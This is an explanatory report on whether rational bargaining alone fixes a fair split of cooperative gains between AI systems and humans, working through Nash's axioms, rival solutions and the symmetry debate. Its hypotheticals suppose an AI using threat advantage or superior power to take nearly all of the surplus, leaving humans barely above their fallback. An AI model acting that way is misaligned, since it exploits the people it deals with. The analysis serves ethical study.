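# Can rationality alone determine a fair division between AI systems and humans?

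## The bargaining problem and what a purely rational answer would need

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how parties who can gain by cooperating divide the gains. Its founding examples were bargaining between an employer and a labour union and trade between two nations. Philosophers later used it to ask whether rules of justice might simply be the terms that self-interested people would agree to, and researchers have since applied it to humans and AI systems. The question behind much of this work is whether rational choice, without any prior commitment to fairness or to anyone's welfare, determines a single division of the gains, and whether that division would be fair.

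Suppose an AI system and a group of humans can jointly produce 100 units of something both want, say electricity. Alone, the humans would have 20 units and the AI 30. If they fail to agree on a division, there is no joint project and each side falls back on what it has alone. Cooperation therefore adds 50 units, and the two sides have to decide where those units go. Somebody might defend any of these divisions:

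| Division | Humans get | AI gets | Humans' gain | AI's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal halves of the total | 50 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Equal gains over the fallbacks | 45 | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| In proportion to the fallbacks | 40 | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Nearly everything to the AI | 21 | 79 | 1 | 49 |

Equal halves does not account for how well each side could have managed without the other. Under equal gains, each side keeps the value of its fallback and they share only the improvement, while the proportional split treats a fallback rather like an investment that earns a return. The last row shows what the AI could get if it made a final offer and the humans accepted because 21 is more than 20.

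### The parts of a bargaining problem

Economists usually work with utility, a number expressing how strongly a party prefers an outcome, rather than with the units themselves. They infer it from choices between gambles. If 30 units has utility 0 and 80 units has utility 1, and the AI is indifferent between 55 units for certain and a gamble that pays 80 units with probability 0.6 and 30 units otherwise, then 55 units must have utility 0.6. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), the origin of modern bargaining theory, lists a few conditions under which such numbers always exist. For instance, a party must be able to rank any two prospects, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C.

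The zero and the unit in that construction are arbitrary. If *u* describes a party's preferences, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a*, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Multiplying all of the AI's utilities by a thousand would not change any of its choices. So within the theory, it is meaningless to call an AI's gain of 0.6 larger or smaller than a human's gain of 0.5. Comparing the gains in the table only compares amounts of electricity. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume for now that each side's utility rises by one for every unit of electricity it receives.

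The feasible set contains every pair of utilities that the parties could reach by agreeing. In the example, it is every pair of non-negative numbers adding up to 100 or less. Nash assumes that this set is convex, since two parties who could agree on either of two outcomes could also agree to let a coin toss decide between them. The disagreement point is the pair of utilities the parties receive if bargaining fails, here (20, 30). Nash sets the zero of each party's utility scale at this point, but the unit of each scale is still arbitrary. A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point, and a bargaining solution is a rule that assigns one agreement to every bargaining problem. The surplus is what agreement yields beyond the sum of the disagreement payoffs, here 100 − 50 = 50. Adding the two parties' payoffs makes sense only because electricity gives them a common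 measure.

In the example, the disagreement point is the same as the no-interaction baseline, which is what each party would have if the other did not exist or the two had never met. The two points can differ. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models humans facing a far more capable AI and treats them separately, because a breakdown can leave the humans with less than they had before, whether through a fight or by losing land, energy and materials to the AI in competition. If a breakdown left the humans with 5 units instead of 20, they would have reason to accept 12. The agreement would be peaceful and voluntary, but the humans would be worse off than if they had never met the AI.

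Almost everyone accepts two requirements on a rational agreement. It should be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other agreement would make one party better off without making another worse off; this excludes giving each side 40 units and wasting 20. It should also be individually rational, meaning that each party gets at least its disagreement utility; this excludes leaving the humans with 15. Together, these requirements mean that the humans' share *h* must satisfy 20 ≤ *h* ≤ 70, with the AI taking 100 − *h*. All four divisions in the table meet both requirements. The philosopher David Gauthier's *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (1979) describes the same range for a single party, from what it would get without an agreement to the most it could get while the others still get what they would have had anyway. Every agreement within every party's range is a candidate, and the hard part is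 choosing among them.

In this report, an AI's "preferences" are patterns in its behaviour, and the term assumes nothing about experience. Mohseni treats preferences as a summary of what AI systems reliably do, and *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability, uses words like "want" in what it calls "a purely behaviorist sense". The evidence is mixed on whether today's systems behave consistently enough to have a utility function. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven language models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted one ranking per model and subject area; the rankings predicted 94% of choices held back from the fitting. But when the researchers promised a model an outcome it ranked highly in return for good work, blind judges preferred the result to work done for a low-ranked outcome only 51% of the time, which is chance.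 Work done after a plain exhortation to try hard won 77% of its comparisons. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports, for every model and dataset it tests, inconsistencies that no single ranking plus random noise can explain. This is compatible with the 94% figure, since one ranking can predict most choices while the misses still follow a pattern. For bargaining theory, these results mean that an AI's utility has to be the ranking that guides its conduct in the bargain, which a questionnaire may not reveal.

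### Three meanings of "rational"

People who expect a rational AI to settle on a fair split may mean quite different things by this, and some arguments are persuasive because they switch between these meanings.

In the thinnest sense, a party is rational if its preferences are consistent and it acts to satisfy them, whatever those preferences are about. Gauthier imagines himself greedily taking the largest piece of cake. When someone protests that this isn't fair, he replies "Of course not", since he was trying to get the largest piece and succeeded.

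A second sense of rationality applies when the outcome depends on other parties' choices too. A party is rational if it makes the best response to what it expects the other parties to do, assuming they are equally rational. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's view that such choices require no special concept of rationality, because other people's acts, like natural disasters, are just facts about an uncertain world. Best responses can leave the division undecided. Suppose humans and an AI each demand a share of 100, and both get what they asked for only if the demands total no more than 100. If the humans expect the AI to demand 75, they do best to ask for 25, and if the AI expects them to ask for 25, it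 does best to demand 75. Demands of 45 and 55 are also an equilibrium.

Finally, "rational" can mean responsive to moral reasons, so that a rational agent sees another's need as a reason to share, whatever the agent itself wants. Gauthier considers a version of this in which whatever is rational must be rational for everyone, so that everyone's preferences count in each person's choice. Fairness then follows almost immediately. He does not use this version because he thinks every defence of it conceals an appeal to morality, though he admits to saying so "quite dogmatically". Small additions like this to the definition of rationality are easy to miss. In *Justice as Fairness*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1958) describes rational persons as knowing their interests, foreseeing consequences and resisting temptation, and then adds that merely knowing others are better off does not greatly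 trouble them. He acknowledges that this last item goes beyond the usual definition.

Arguments about fair division differ in which of these senses of rationality they use. Axiomatic theories, including Nash's, assume consistent preferences and then add conditions on the agreement itself. Debates over utility scales also concern rationality as consistency. Arguments about threats, patience, outside options and commitments rest on best response, as does the argument that many different splits can be rational. The dispute over symmetry is largely about whether best response among equally rational parties already implies equal treatment. Models such as Mohseni's assume consistency and use a bargaining solution to determine the outcome. Only the hope that a very intelligent AI would reason its way to impartiality needs rationality in the moral sense. Experiments on people and language models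 record behavior, and an even split may result from rationality in any of these senses or from habit.

### What the strong claim needs

The strong claim is that rationality alone determines a fair division between AI systems and humans. For that to hold, four things must be true:

1. A solution exists: there is an agreement that rational parties would reach.
2. It is unique.
3. It follows from rationality, without a premise about what is valuable or who deserves what.
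4. It is fair.

Existence is the least troublesome requirement, though theorists did not always take it for granted. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, had worked out what a game is worth to each player only for two-person games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Nash wanted to find a definite "solution" for bargaining too, meaning the amount of satisfaction each party should expect.

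A unique answer is harder to secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* describes Gerald Gaus's argument that parties who resemble real people will agree that some contracts are better than none, but will rank those contracts differently. On this argument, a single answer appears only once the theorist has abstracted away the disagreements that made a contract necessary. Bargaining theorists narrow the options with the symmetry axiom, which gives equal utility gains to parties whose positions are described identically. Thrasher (2013), in *Uniqueness and Symmetry in Bargaining Theories of Justice*, argues that symmetry is a substantive constraint that rationality does not imply. If he is right, theories that rely on it reach a unique answer by assuming something beyond rationality. Thoma (2015), in *Bargaining and the impartiality of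 the social contract*, replies with a derivation of symmetry that she says uses no moral assumptions. The strong claim therefore depends in large part on whether symmetry follows from rationality alone.

Even without that dispute, the third condition is in doubt. No known solution has every property that theorists find attractive in a bargaining procedure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) concludes that any trade-off among these properties commits a theorist to certain normative judgments. A rationality that includes responsiveness to moral reasons might meet the third condition, but only with a separate argument that those reasons bind an agent who does not already care about them.

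The fourth condition needs a standard of fairness that is independent of the bargain. Otherwise "fair" means "what rational bargainers would accept", and the condition adds nothing. Nash calls the outcomes on which his two parties might agree "fair bargains" but does not say what makes them fair.

### Why anyone hoped for it

The hope that rationality alone can settle what is fair is older than AI. Contractarianism is the view that moral rules are the ones self-interested, rational parties would agree to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the social contract, its appeal is that it replaces the question "why be moral?" with the less troubling "why be rational?" We would only need to show a selfish person where their own interests lie, not persuade them to care about others. People understandably want the same assurance about an AI whose goals they cannot vouch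 for.

Gauthier set out to supply it, starting from a theory of choice which, in his words, "itself raises no moral issues". His example is a group of factories that share the same air. Each saves money by releasing its waste, whatever the others do, but the combined damage to them exceeds the savings, so they would all gain from a general agreement to stop. Because some factories suffer little from the smoke or would pay a lot for cleaner methods, the agreement must include compensation, and many schedules of compensation would leave everybody better off. To choose among them, Gauthier proposed a rule that makes the largest proportional concession by any party as small as possible, and argued that the resulting bargain is both rational and fair. His book *Morals by Agreement* (1986) developed the idea into a full theory meant to derive morality from "the non-moral premises of rational choice",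 a phrase quoted in Moore's *Gauthier contractarian morality*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, by 2013 he had stopped treating the problem as one of bargaining.

Rawls had made the main objection in 1958, in a footnote about two musicians. In a 1954 lecture, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite had used game theory to divide playing time between Luke, a pianist, and Matthew, a trumpeter, who disturb each other when both play. Luke prefers silence to both playing at once, while Matthew prefers both playing to silence. Failure to agree therefore hurts Matthew less, and Braithwaite's calculation gave him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. In Rawls's version, Matthew is a drummer who does not care whether Luke plays, and the same reasoning lets him play whenever he likes. "To each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness," Rawls wrote.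 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory applies three well-known solutions to the case and all of them favour Matthew, so the problem is not specific to Braithwaite's formula.

Rawls did not object to game theory as mathematics, or as an account of how rational and amoral egoists might behave. But he denied that one can arrive at fairness by taking the parties' actual preferences and positions as given. In his account, people first agree on general principles for judging complaints, knowing that the principles will bind them later in circumstances they cannot foresee. He also assumes that they are equal enough in power that none can dominate the rest. Both features help with the fourth condition, but a contractarian has to explain how either could come from rationality alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractarianism, if the theory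 brings in prior moral norms, it becomes unclear what the agreement contributes, but if it leaves the starting point unconstrained, the parties may still end up dividing by threat advantage.

Gauthier refused to assume equal power, and followed the consequences further than his critics had. He imagines a planet with two islands. The Purple People have a just and prosperous society. The Green People's society is squalid and close to collapse, and they cannot cross the sea. The Purples discover the Greens and could wipe them out without risking serious retaliation. One Purple party proposes trade on terms that improve on both peoples' present situation. Another replies that the present situation would not continue without an agreement, because the Purples' best course would then be to eliminate the Greens and take their resources, so there is nothing to bargain about. Gauthier thought this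 would be plainly wrong, but saw no defence against it without a constraint on the starting point, something like a ban on bettering oneself by making others worse off. He did not claim to have derived that constraint from rational choice.

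## Four sets of axioms and the different splits they give

Unlike Gauthier's missing constraint, which concerned where bargaining starts, Nash's conditions apply to the outcome. He listed a few properties that an agreement between rational parties should have and proved that only one bargaining solution has them all, without modeling the offers, bluffs and concessions of a real negotiation. Other theorists then replaced one property or another and derived different solutions with equally sound proofs.

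Several well-known solutions coincide when the edge of the feasible set is straight, as Trockel points out, and differ elsewhere only because of a fourth axiom. The edge is straight in the electricity example, where Nash's solution and two of its three main rivals give the humans 45 units and the AI 55. These three solutions can differ only if at least one party's utility is curved.

Suppose a human and an AI must divide one unit of a resource, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The AI's utility equals its share, so it is indifferent between half the unit for certain and a coin toss for all or nothing. The human's utility is the square root of the share. Since √¼ = ½, the human would accept a quarter for certain in place of the same coin toss. If the human gets *h*, the utilities are √*h* and 1 − *h*, and both range from 0 to 1.

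### Nash's theorem

Write *S* for the feasible set, *d* = (*d*₁, *d*₂) for the disagreement point and *F*(*S*, *d*) for the agreement that a solution selects, with the human as party 1 and the AI as party 2. Nash's conditions are:

1. Efficiency. If *S* contains a point *y* that gives both parties more than *x* does, then *F*(*S*, *d*) ≠ *x*.
2. Symmetry. If *d*₁ = *d*₂, and *S* contains (*b*, *a*) whenever it contains (*a*, *b*), then *F*(*S*, *d*) gives both parties the same utility.
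3. Scale invariance. If we replace each party's utility *u* by *ku* + *c*, with *k* positive and with *k* and *c* free to differ between the parties, the selected point undergoes the same replacement. The physical agreement stays the same.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives. If *S* lies inside a larger set *T* with the same disagreement point, and *F*(*T*, *d*) is in *S*, then *F*(*S*, *d*) = *F*(*T*, *d*).

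Nash thought the third condition followed from the fact that units of utility are arbitrary, so he did not list it as an axiom. He proved that only the agreement that maximises the product of the gains, (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂), satisfies all four conditions.

1. Find the agreement with the largest product. Here √*h*(1 − *h*) peaks at *h* = 1/3, where the utilities are 0.577 and 0.667. There is only one such point, because if two points tied for the largest product, the point halfway between them would have a larger one.
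2. Change the units so that this point becomes (1, 1). That means multiplying the human's utility by 1.73 and the AI's by 1.5. The largest product is now 1.
3. Show that no feasible pair of utilities now adds up to more than 2. Suppose some pair (*p*, *q*) did. By convexity, every point between it and (1, 1) would be feasible too. Moving a fraction *e* of the way from (1, 1) changes the product to 1 + *e*(*p* + *q* − 2) + *e*²(*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), which is more than 1 when *e* is small enough. But 1 was the largest product.
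4. The whole feasible set therefore lies on one side of the line *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 2 and touches it at (1, 1). Draw a square with one side along that line, centred on the diagonal *u*₁ = *u*₂ and big enough to contain the set. If the square were the feasible set, the problem would be symmetric, so the solution would lie on the diagonal, and efficiency would push it out to (1, 1).
5. Now shrink the square back to the real feasible set. The point (1, 1) is still available, so by the fourth axiom it is still the solution. Undoing the change of units gives the human a third of the resource.

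It is easy to check the other direction, that maximising the product does satisfy all four axioms.

The symmetry axiom applies directly only to the square, a problem neither party faces. The real problem is asymmetric because one party's utility is curved and the other's is linear. Scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives extend the equal treatment to the real problem, and most rival theories reject one of those two axioms.

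### Three rival rules

Suppose the AI can use at most two thirds of the unit. Nash's agreement already gives it exactly that share, so the agreement is still feasible and, by the fourth axiom, does not change. The AI gets everything it can use, and the human gains nothing from dealing with a partner that needs less.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the fourth axiom. Their solution, which Howard Raiffa had proposed earlier, gives both parties the same fraction of their best possible gains and makes that fraction as large as possible. A party's best possible gain is the most it could gain while the other still receives its disagreement utility. In the original problem both best gains are 1, so √*h* = 1 − *h* and the human gets 0.382 of the unit. If the AI can use only two thirds of the unit, its best gain falls to 0.667 and the human's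 share rises to 0.52.

The replacement axiom is monotonicity. If the feasible set grows and the other party's best gain stays the same, a party must not end up with less. Nash's solution violates even a weaker version, by the economist Alvin Roth, which applies only when neither party's best gain changes. Suppose the resource first comes in two lumps, of 0.382 and 0.618. The parties can give everything to the human, give everything to the AI, give the human the small lump and the AI the large one, or draw lots among these three allocations. The allocations have utilities (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.618, 0.618), so the problem is symmetric and Nash's axioms give the human 0.382 of the resource. If the resource then becomes fully divisible, the parties gain new possible agreements and keep all the old ones, and neither party's best outcome changes. Yet the human's share under Nash's solution drops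 to 0.333.

The proof of the Kalai–Smorodinsky theorem can use the same two problems. By symmetry and efficiency, each party gets 0.618 in the lumpy problem. When the resource becomes divisible, monotonicity requires that each party still get at least 0.618, and the only agreement that does this is 0.618 each. If the parties' best gains are unequal, they are first rescaled to 1. For two parties, Gauthier's proposal to minimize the largest proportional concession is the same rule, since a party that gets 62% of its best gain has conceded the other 38%.

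Kalai (1977) gave up scale invariance in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*. His simplest solution, the egalitarian rule, gives both parties the largest equal gain in utility that is feasible. Kıbrıs (2008) derives this rule in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* from symmetry, a weak form of efficiency, independence from where each utility scale's zero is set, and a much stronger monotonicity axiom, under which no party loses when the feasible set grows.

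In the worked example the egalitarian rule also gives the human 0.382, but only because both utility scales run from 0 to 1. Writing the human's utility as 2√*h* doesn't change the human's choices, but equal gains now require 2√*h* = 1 − *h*, so the human's share falls to 0.17. Halving the original utility instead would raise the share to 0.61. The rule makes sense only if a unit of human utility and a unit of AI utility measure the same thing. Equalising gains after doubling the human's utility is the same as giving the AI twice the human's gain on the original scales. Kalai's family of proportional solutions contains one rule for every such ratio.

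One could also maximise the sum of the utilities, but that is just as sensitive to units. If the human's utilities are doubled, the sum becomes 2√*h* + 1 − *h*, which is largest when the human takes everything. The relative utilitarian rule avoids this by rescaling each party's utility before adding, so that disagreement counts as 0 and the party's best possible outcome as 1. Here it gives the human 1/4. Moving from Nash's split to this one lowers the human's rescaled utility by 0.077 and raises the AI's by 0.083, so the sum rises. Pivato (2007) acknowledges in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* that the rescaling amounts to "effectively legislating" that one party's best outcome is morally equivalent to another's.

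| Rule | What it does | Human's share | Human's share if the AI can use only 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Maximises the product of gains | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Gives equal fractions of best gains | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Egalitarian | Gives equal gains | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Egalitarian, human's numbers doubled | Gives equal gains | 0.17 | 0.11, with 0.22 unused |
| Relative utilitarian | Maximises the sum of rescaled gains | 0.25 | 0.33 |

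Kalai's theorem needs a weak form of efficiency because of the waste in the fourth row. The AI has reached its limit there, and giving the leftover resource to the human would make the gains unequal.

One argument for the relative utilitarian rule appeals to rationality. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, requires the group to choose as a single agent with consistent preferences over gambles would. Such an agent never strictly prefers a lottery to every one of its prizes. Nash's rule can fail this test. Suppose only two agreements are available, with utilities (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1). Each has a product of 0.2. A coin toss between them gives each side an expected utility of 0.6, for a product of 0.36, so Nash's rule ranks the toss above both agreements. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule fails too. Two axioms about lotteries, together with milder versions of Nash's conditions, lead to the relative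 utilitarian rule.

Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both parties a chance. Peitler replies that they may value the experience of a public procedure, want a way to break ties, or want to guard against a biased arbitrator, and that none of these reasons requires the group to prefer a toss held in secret. I do not find this reply decisive as an argument from rationality alone.

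Even if each party has consistent preferences, it doesn't follow that the pair has a single set of preferences. Someone has to decide that the pair should behave like one agent. The rule also leaves many divisions tied. In the electricity example, every efficient division has the same rescaled sum, so leaving the humans with their original 20 units ranks equally with splitting the surplus equally.

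Pivato argues instead from self-interest under uncertainty. Suppose people must choose one rule for a long series of future bargains and expect to occupy each role equally often. For a certain class of random problems, the relative utilitarian rule gives them the highest average utility of any rule that does not depend on the units used to measure utility. But a human negotiating with an AI cannot expect to occupy the AI's role, so the argument applies here only if both sides agree to reason as if they might trade places.

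### Without the symmetry axiom

If we delete symmetry and keep Nash's other axioms, a whole family of solutions qualifies. Each maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p* × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^(1 − *p*)

for some weight *p* between 0 and 1. This is the asymmetric Nash solution, and theorists read *p* as the human's bargaining power. In the worked example the human's share comes to *p*/(2 − *p*). Equal weights give the familiar third. A weight of 0.4 gives a quarter, 0.1 gives about 5%, and 0.01 gives half of one percent. Since some weight produces every possible division, the remaining axioms exclude nothing in this problem except the waste of resources.

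The axioms do still require a pair to use the same weight in every bargain. If the human's weight is 0.4 and the pair later divide something that both value linearly, the human must get 40% of it. In principle, an observer could work out the weight from one bargain and predict all the others. But the axioms give no reason to start from any particular weight.

Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, shows that the efficiency axiom is redundant if each party must get strictly more than its disagreement utility, which makes it clearer how little these axioms contain. Suppose a rule gives utilities of (0.4, 0.6) in the worked example, although (0.5, 0.75) is available. Multiplying every feasible pair by 0.8 produces a smaller set inside the old one. This set still contains (0.4, 0.6), because (0.5, 0.75) has moved there, so independence of irrelevant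 alternatives requires the rule to select (0.4, 0.6) again. But scale invariance requires it to select (0.32, 0.48), so an inefficient rule cannot satisfy both axioms.

This proof does not use symmetry. Scale invariance, independence of irrelevant alternatives and a strict gain for everyone guarantee an outcome on the edge of the feasible set, but they do not determine where on the edge it falls, so they would allow a human share of one part in a million.

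Without the requirement of a strict gain, the axioms no longer guarantee each party a share of the surplus. Kıbrıs considers the dictatorial rule, which gives one party the most it can get while everyone else stays at the disagreement point. This rule satisfies scale invariance, independence of irrelevant alternatives and the strongest monotonicity axiom. An AI that always takes the entire surplus is therefore consistent by these standards.

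The rival rules have the same problem. The egalitarian rule becomes Kalai's proportional family, Peitler characterises a relative utilitarian rule with unequal weights, and Kıbrıs mentions asymmetric versions of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

### Gains or sacrifices

Even with symmetry, Nash's axioms depend on how one describes the problem. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff recounts a negotiation between his company and a partner 2,000 times its size. The partner could buy ingredients more cheaply, which would save $5 million, and asked for 80% of the savings. It argued that money mattered so little to it that it needed more dollars to get the same benefit. Nalebuff's side answered that if money mattered so little, the partner could easily give up 80%. A human community could have the same argument with an AI that has enormous resources.

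Nalebuff illustrates this with Abe and Bea, who are dividing a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, while Abe is full after two thirds. Each values every bite equally until full, and without a deal neither gets any. Nash's solution gives them half each, just as it would if Abe wanted the whole serving. Abe therefore gets 75% of what he wants, while Bea gets 50%.

We can also apply the same four axioms to what each person gives up relative to their best outcome. We first rescale Abe's sacrifices so that reducing his by one unit increases Bea's by one unit. The set of options is not yet symmetric, so we add worse options until it is. Symmetry and efficiency then require equal sacrifices on the new scale, and independence of irrelevant alternatives lets us remove the added options without changing the result. Abe now gets a third of the broccoli and Bea two thirds. In the resource example,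 the same procedure gives the human 4/9 instead of 1/3.

One can defend the usual framing because disagreement can actually happen, whereas the parties can almost never both have their best outcomes. Nalebuff also objects to the sacrifice version because some of the options added to make the set symmetric would leave Abe worse off than no deal, so he would reject them immediately. But Nalebuff makes a similar objection to the version based on gains, which gives Abe credit for broccoli he never wanted. Experiments do not settle which framing people use. Nalebuff cites one from 1974 in which the results were closer to equal sacrifices, and another from 1979 in which eight of nine results were at or near equal gains.

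His remedy is to apply independence of irrelevant alternatives only when both parties' best outcomes stay the same and every option is at least as good as disagreement for both. Any solution that satisfies this restricted axiom, Nash's other axioms and a continuity condition must lie between the relative utilitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. In the worked example, the human's share must therefore be between 0.25 and 0.38. Nash's share of 1/3 is within this range, but the axioms don't favor it over other shares there, and 4/9 is outside the range. Each of the two solutions at the ends of the range gives the same split whether one counts gains or sacrifices.

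### Consistency, convenience or fairness

Efficiency looks like the axiom closest to plain rationality, since both parties would prefer to avoid waste. But Roth proved that Nash did not need to assume it, and in *Weakest collective rationality and the Nash bargaining solution*, Anbarci and Sun (2011) derive the same solution from a condition weaker than either efficiency or Roth's substitute. Efficiency also does not determine who gets what, because an agreement that gives the AI everything can be efficient.

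Scale invariance is a matter of consistency as long as utilities carry no information beyond each party's own choices, because relabelling the same preferences should not change who gets what. But the axiom also prevents a solution from using comparisons between the parties, such as the fact that one is starving and the other has plenty. Anyone who thinks such comparisons are possible and relevant has a fairness reason to drop it. A stronger axiom would require the solution to pick the same outcome after any change of numbers that preserves each party's ranking of outcomes, even one that distorts its attitude to gambles. Kıbrıs reports Lloyd Shapley's result that, for two parties, this leaves only dictatorship and permanent disagreement.

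Independence of irrelevant alternatives would be a consistency requirement for a single person. Someone who chooses fish from a menu of fish, beef and pasta has no reason to switch when the pasta runs out. But when two parties bargain, options that neither chooses can still support a claim. Nakamura (2025) describes the standard criticism that the axiom holds the choice fixed even when a smaller feasible set changes the balance of bargaining power. Nash argued that if two rational people would choose a certain agreement from a large set, they should be willing to promise in advance to consider only a smaller set that contains it. This defence works for parties who had the larger set and gave part of it up. It is less convincing when the extra options never existed, as with an AI that could never use more than two thirds of the resource.

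A better argument for Nash's solution comes from a procedure that Van Damme published in 1986, in which each party names a rule. If the two rules conflict, neither party may receive more than its own rule assigned it, and both rules are then applied to the smaller problem, repeatedly if necessary. Suppose the human names Kalai–Smorodinsky and the AI names Nash. The AI's claim stays the same, because removing those options doesn't change Nash's solution. The human's claim falls from 0.382 to 0.356, then to 0.344, and continues toward a third. Kıbrıs reports that, for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both parties to name Nash's. But the procedure repeatedly removes options, which favours the one rule unaffected by such removals, so a human who preferred Kalai–Smorodinsky would have reason to reject the procedure too.

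Monotonicity is more openly a view about fairness. A party with consistent preferences can accept a smaller share when the joint opportunities grow, and often has to. The axiom is that nobody should lose from an improvement, and its versions differ on which improvements count. Symmetry is harder to classify. Nash justified it by assuming that the parties have equal bargaining skill, a factual claim that is doubtful when one party is a far more capable AI. Whether reason requires equal treatment even when bargaining skill is unequal is a separate dispute.

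All four rules also assume, though none of the lists includes it, that only utilities matter, so two negotiations with the same feasible set and the same disagreement point must end the same way. If the utilities are the same, the division doesn't depend on whether the humans want the electricity for a hospital or for decorative lighting, or on which side built the power station. Economists call this assumption welfarism, and Kıbrıs notes that it has drawn criticism.

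## Whether reason requires treating the parties symmetrically

Without the symmetry axiom, Nash's other conditions allow an AI to take almost all of the surplus. Anyone who expects rationality to produce a fair division therefore has to explain why two rational parties in identical positions must gain equally.

Nash wrote in 1950 that the symmetry axiom expresses "equality of bargaining skill". On that reading, one party can get more by bargaining better without either party being irrational.

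Nash soon changed his mind about symmetry. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), he derived a solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation. In the paper he published under the same title in 1953, he called his earlier remark about bargaining skill a mistake. He now took symmetry to mean that only differences in the mathematical description of the game count, such as what each party can do and what it wants. He thought bargaining skill was largely skill at misleading people, and fully rational parties who know each other's preferences cannot be misled.

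This matters when one party is a far more capable AI. Under the 1953 reading, the symmetry axiom holds even if the AI is the better negotiator, but only because Nash assumes that neither party has the kind of ignorance a better negotiator would exploit. Humans may not know what the AI wants or how long it would actually hold out.

### Harsanyi's defence and Zeuthen's rule

The economist John Harsanyi tried to derive equal treatment from what rational parties can expect of each other. In 1956 he argued that two parties in completely symmetric positions will share the gain equally, because neither would give the other better terms than it would get in return. He restated the point a year later, arguing that a rational bargainer does not expect an equally rational opponent to concede more than he himself would under similar conditions.

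Harsanyi connected this idea with a rule that the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had proposed in 1930. After both parties have made proposals, each can accept the other's or hold out for its own and risk a breakdown. Zeuthen asked how large a risk each would tolerate before giving in. If party 1's own proposal is worth *a* to it and the other's is worth *a*′, both measured from the disagreement point, holding out is worthwhile as long as the risk is below (*a* − *a*′)/*a*. The party with the lower limit makes the next concession, which must be large enough to make the other party's limit the lower one.

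In the earlier example, the human's utility is the square root of its share and the AI's utility equals its share. The human opens by asking for 64% of the resource, and the AI offers the human 16%.

| Human asks for | AI offers the human | Human's risk limit | AI's risk limit | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.16 | 50% | 57% | Human |
| 0.49 | 0.16 | 43% | 39% | AI |
| 0.49 | 0.25 | 29% | 32% | Human |
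| 0.36 | 0.25 | 17% | 15% | AI |

The proposals converge on one third, which is Nash's solution. Let the human's proposal give utilities (*a*, *b*) and the AI's proposal (*a*′, *b*′). The human's limit is 1 − *a*′/*a* and the AI's is 1 − *b*/*b*′. The human's limit is lower exactly when *a*′/*a* is greater than *b*/*b*′, that is, when *a*′*b*′ is greater than *ab*. So the party whose proposal has the smaller product of utilities always concedes, and it must then make a proposal with a larger product. Provided the concessions do not shrink to nothing too early, this continues until no proposal has a larger product.

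It is unclear why a self-interested party would follow this rule. In the second row, the AI will tolerate a 39% risk of breakdown. If it believes there is only a 10% chance that the human will hold firm, it should hold firm itself, however high the human's limit is. Comparing the two limits makes sense for the AI only if it expects the human to compare them too, and to hold firm whenever the human's limit is higher.

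Other rules would work just as well if both parties expected them. A party's required chance of success is one minus its risk limit, and under Zeuthen's rule the party with the higher required chance concedes. Both sides could instead expect the human to concede unless its required chance is below the square of the AI's. In the second row, the human's required chance is 0.57 and the square of the AI's is 0.37, so under this biased rule the human concedes again. The proposals then converge on 20% for the human, which is the asymmetric Nash solution with twice as much weight on the AI as on the human. Zeuthen's rule produces equal weights because it already treats the two risk limits alike.

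### Schelling's eighty dollars

Harsanyi's opponent, Thomas Schelling, was an economist who worked on nuclear strategy. In *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games* (1958), he separated two claims in Harsanyi's defence of symmetry. The first is that every bargaining problem has an outcome that any rational player would recognise as the solution. The second is that mathematical symmetry identifies this outcome. Schelling was willing to grant the first for the sake of argument and asked whether anything in the players' rationality supports the second.

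Suppose A and B will receive $100 if they can agree how to divide it, and their utilities are proportional to dollars. They quickly agree on $80 for A and $20 for B. Schelling challenges the reader to find B's mistake. B expected A to demand $80, knew that A expected to get it, and knew that A knew B was ready to settle for $20. All these beliefs were true, and A's beliefs matched them. One can define rational players as players who split equally, but then the symmetry axiom is assumed in the definition, not derived.

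Asking the two how they formed their expectations does not show that either is irrational. Perhaps a sign on the blackboard said to split the money 80-20, or they had read that an earlier pair divided it that way. If each knows that the other will follow the sign, it is rational to follow it too. We may be puzzled that they managed to agree this way, but in Schelling's words "the feat claims admiration as much as contempt".

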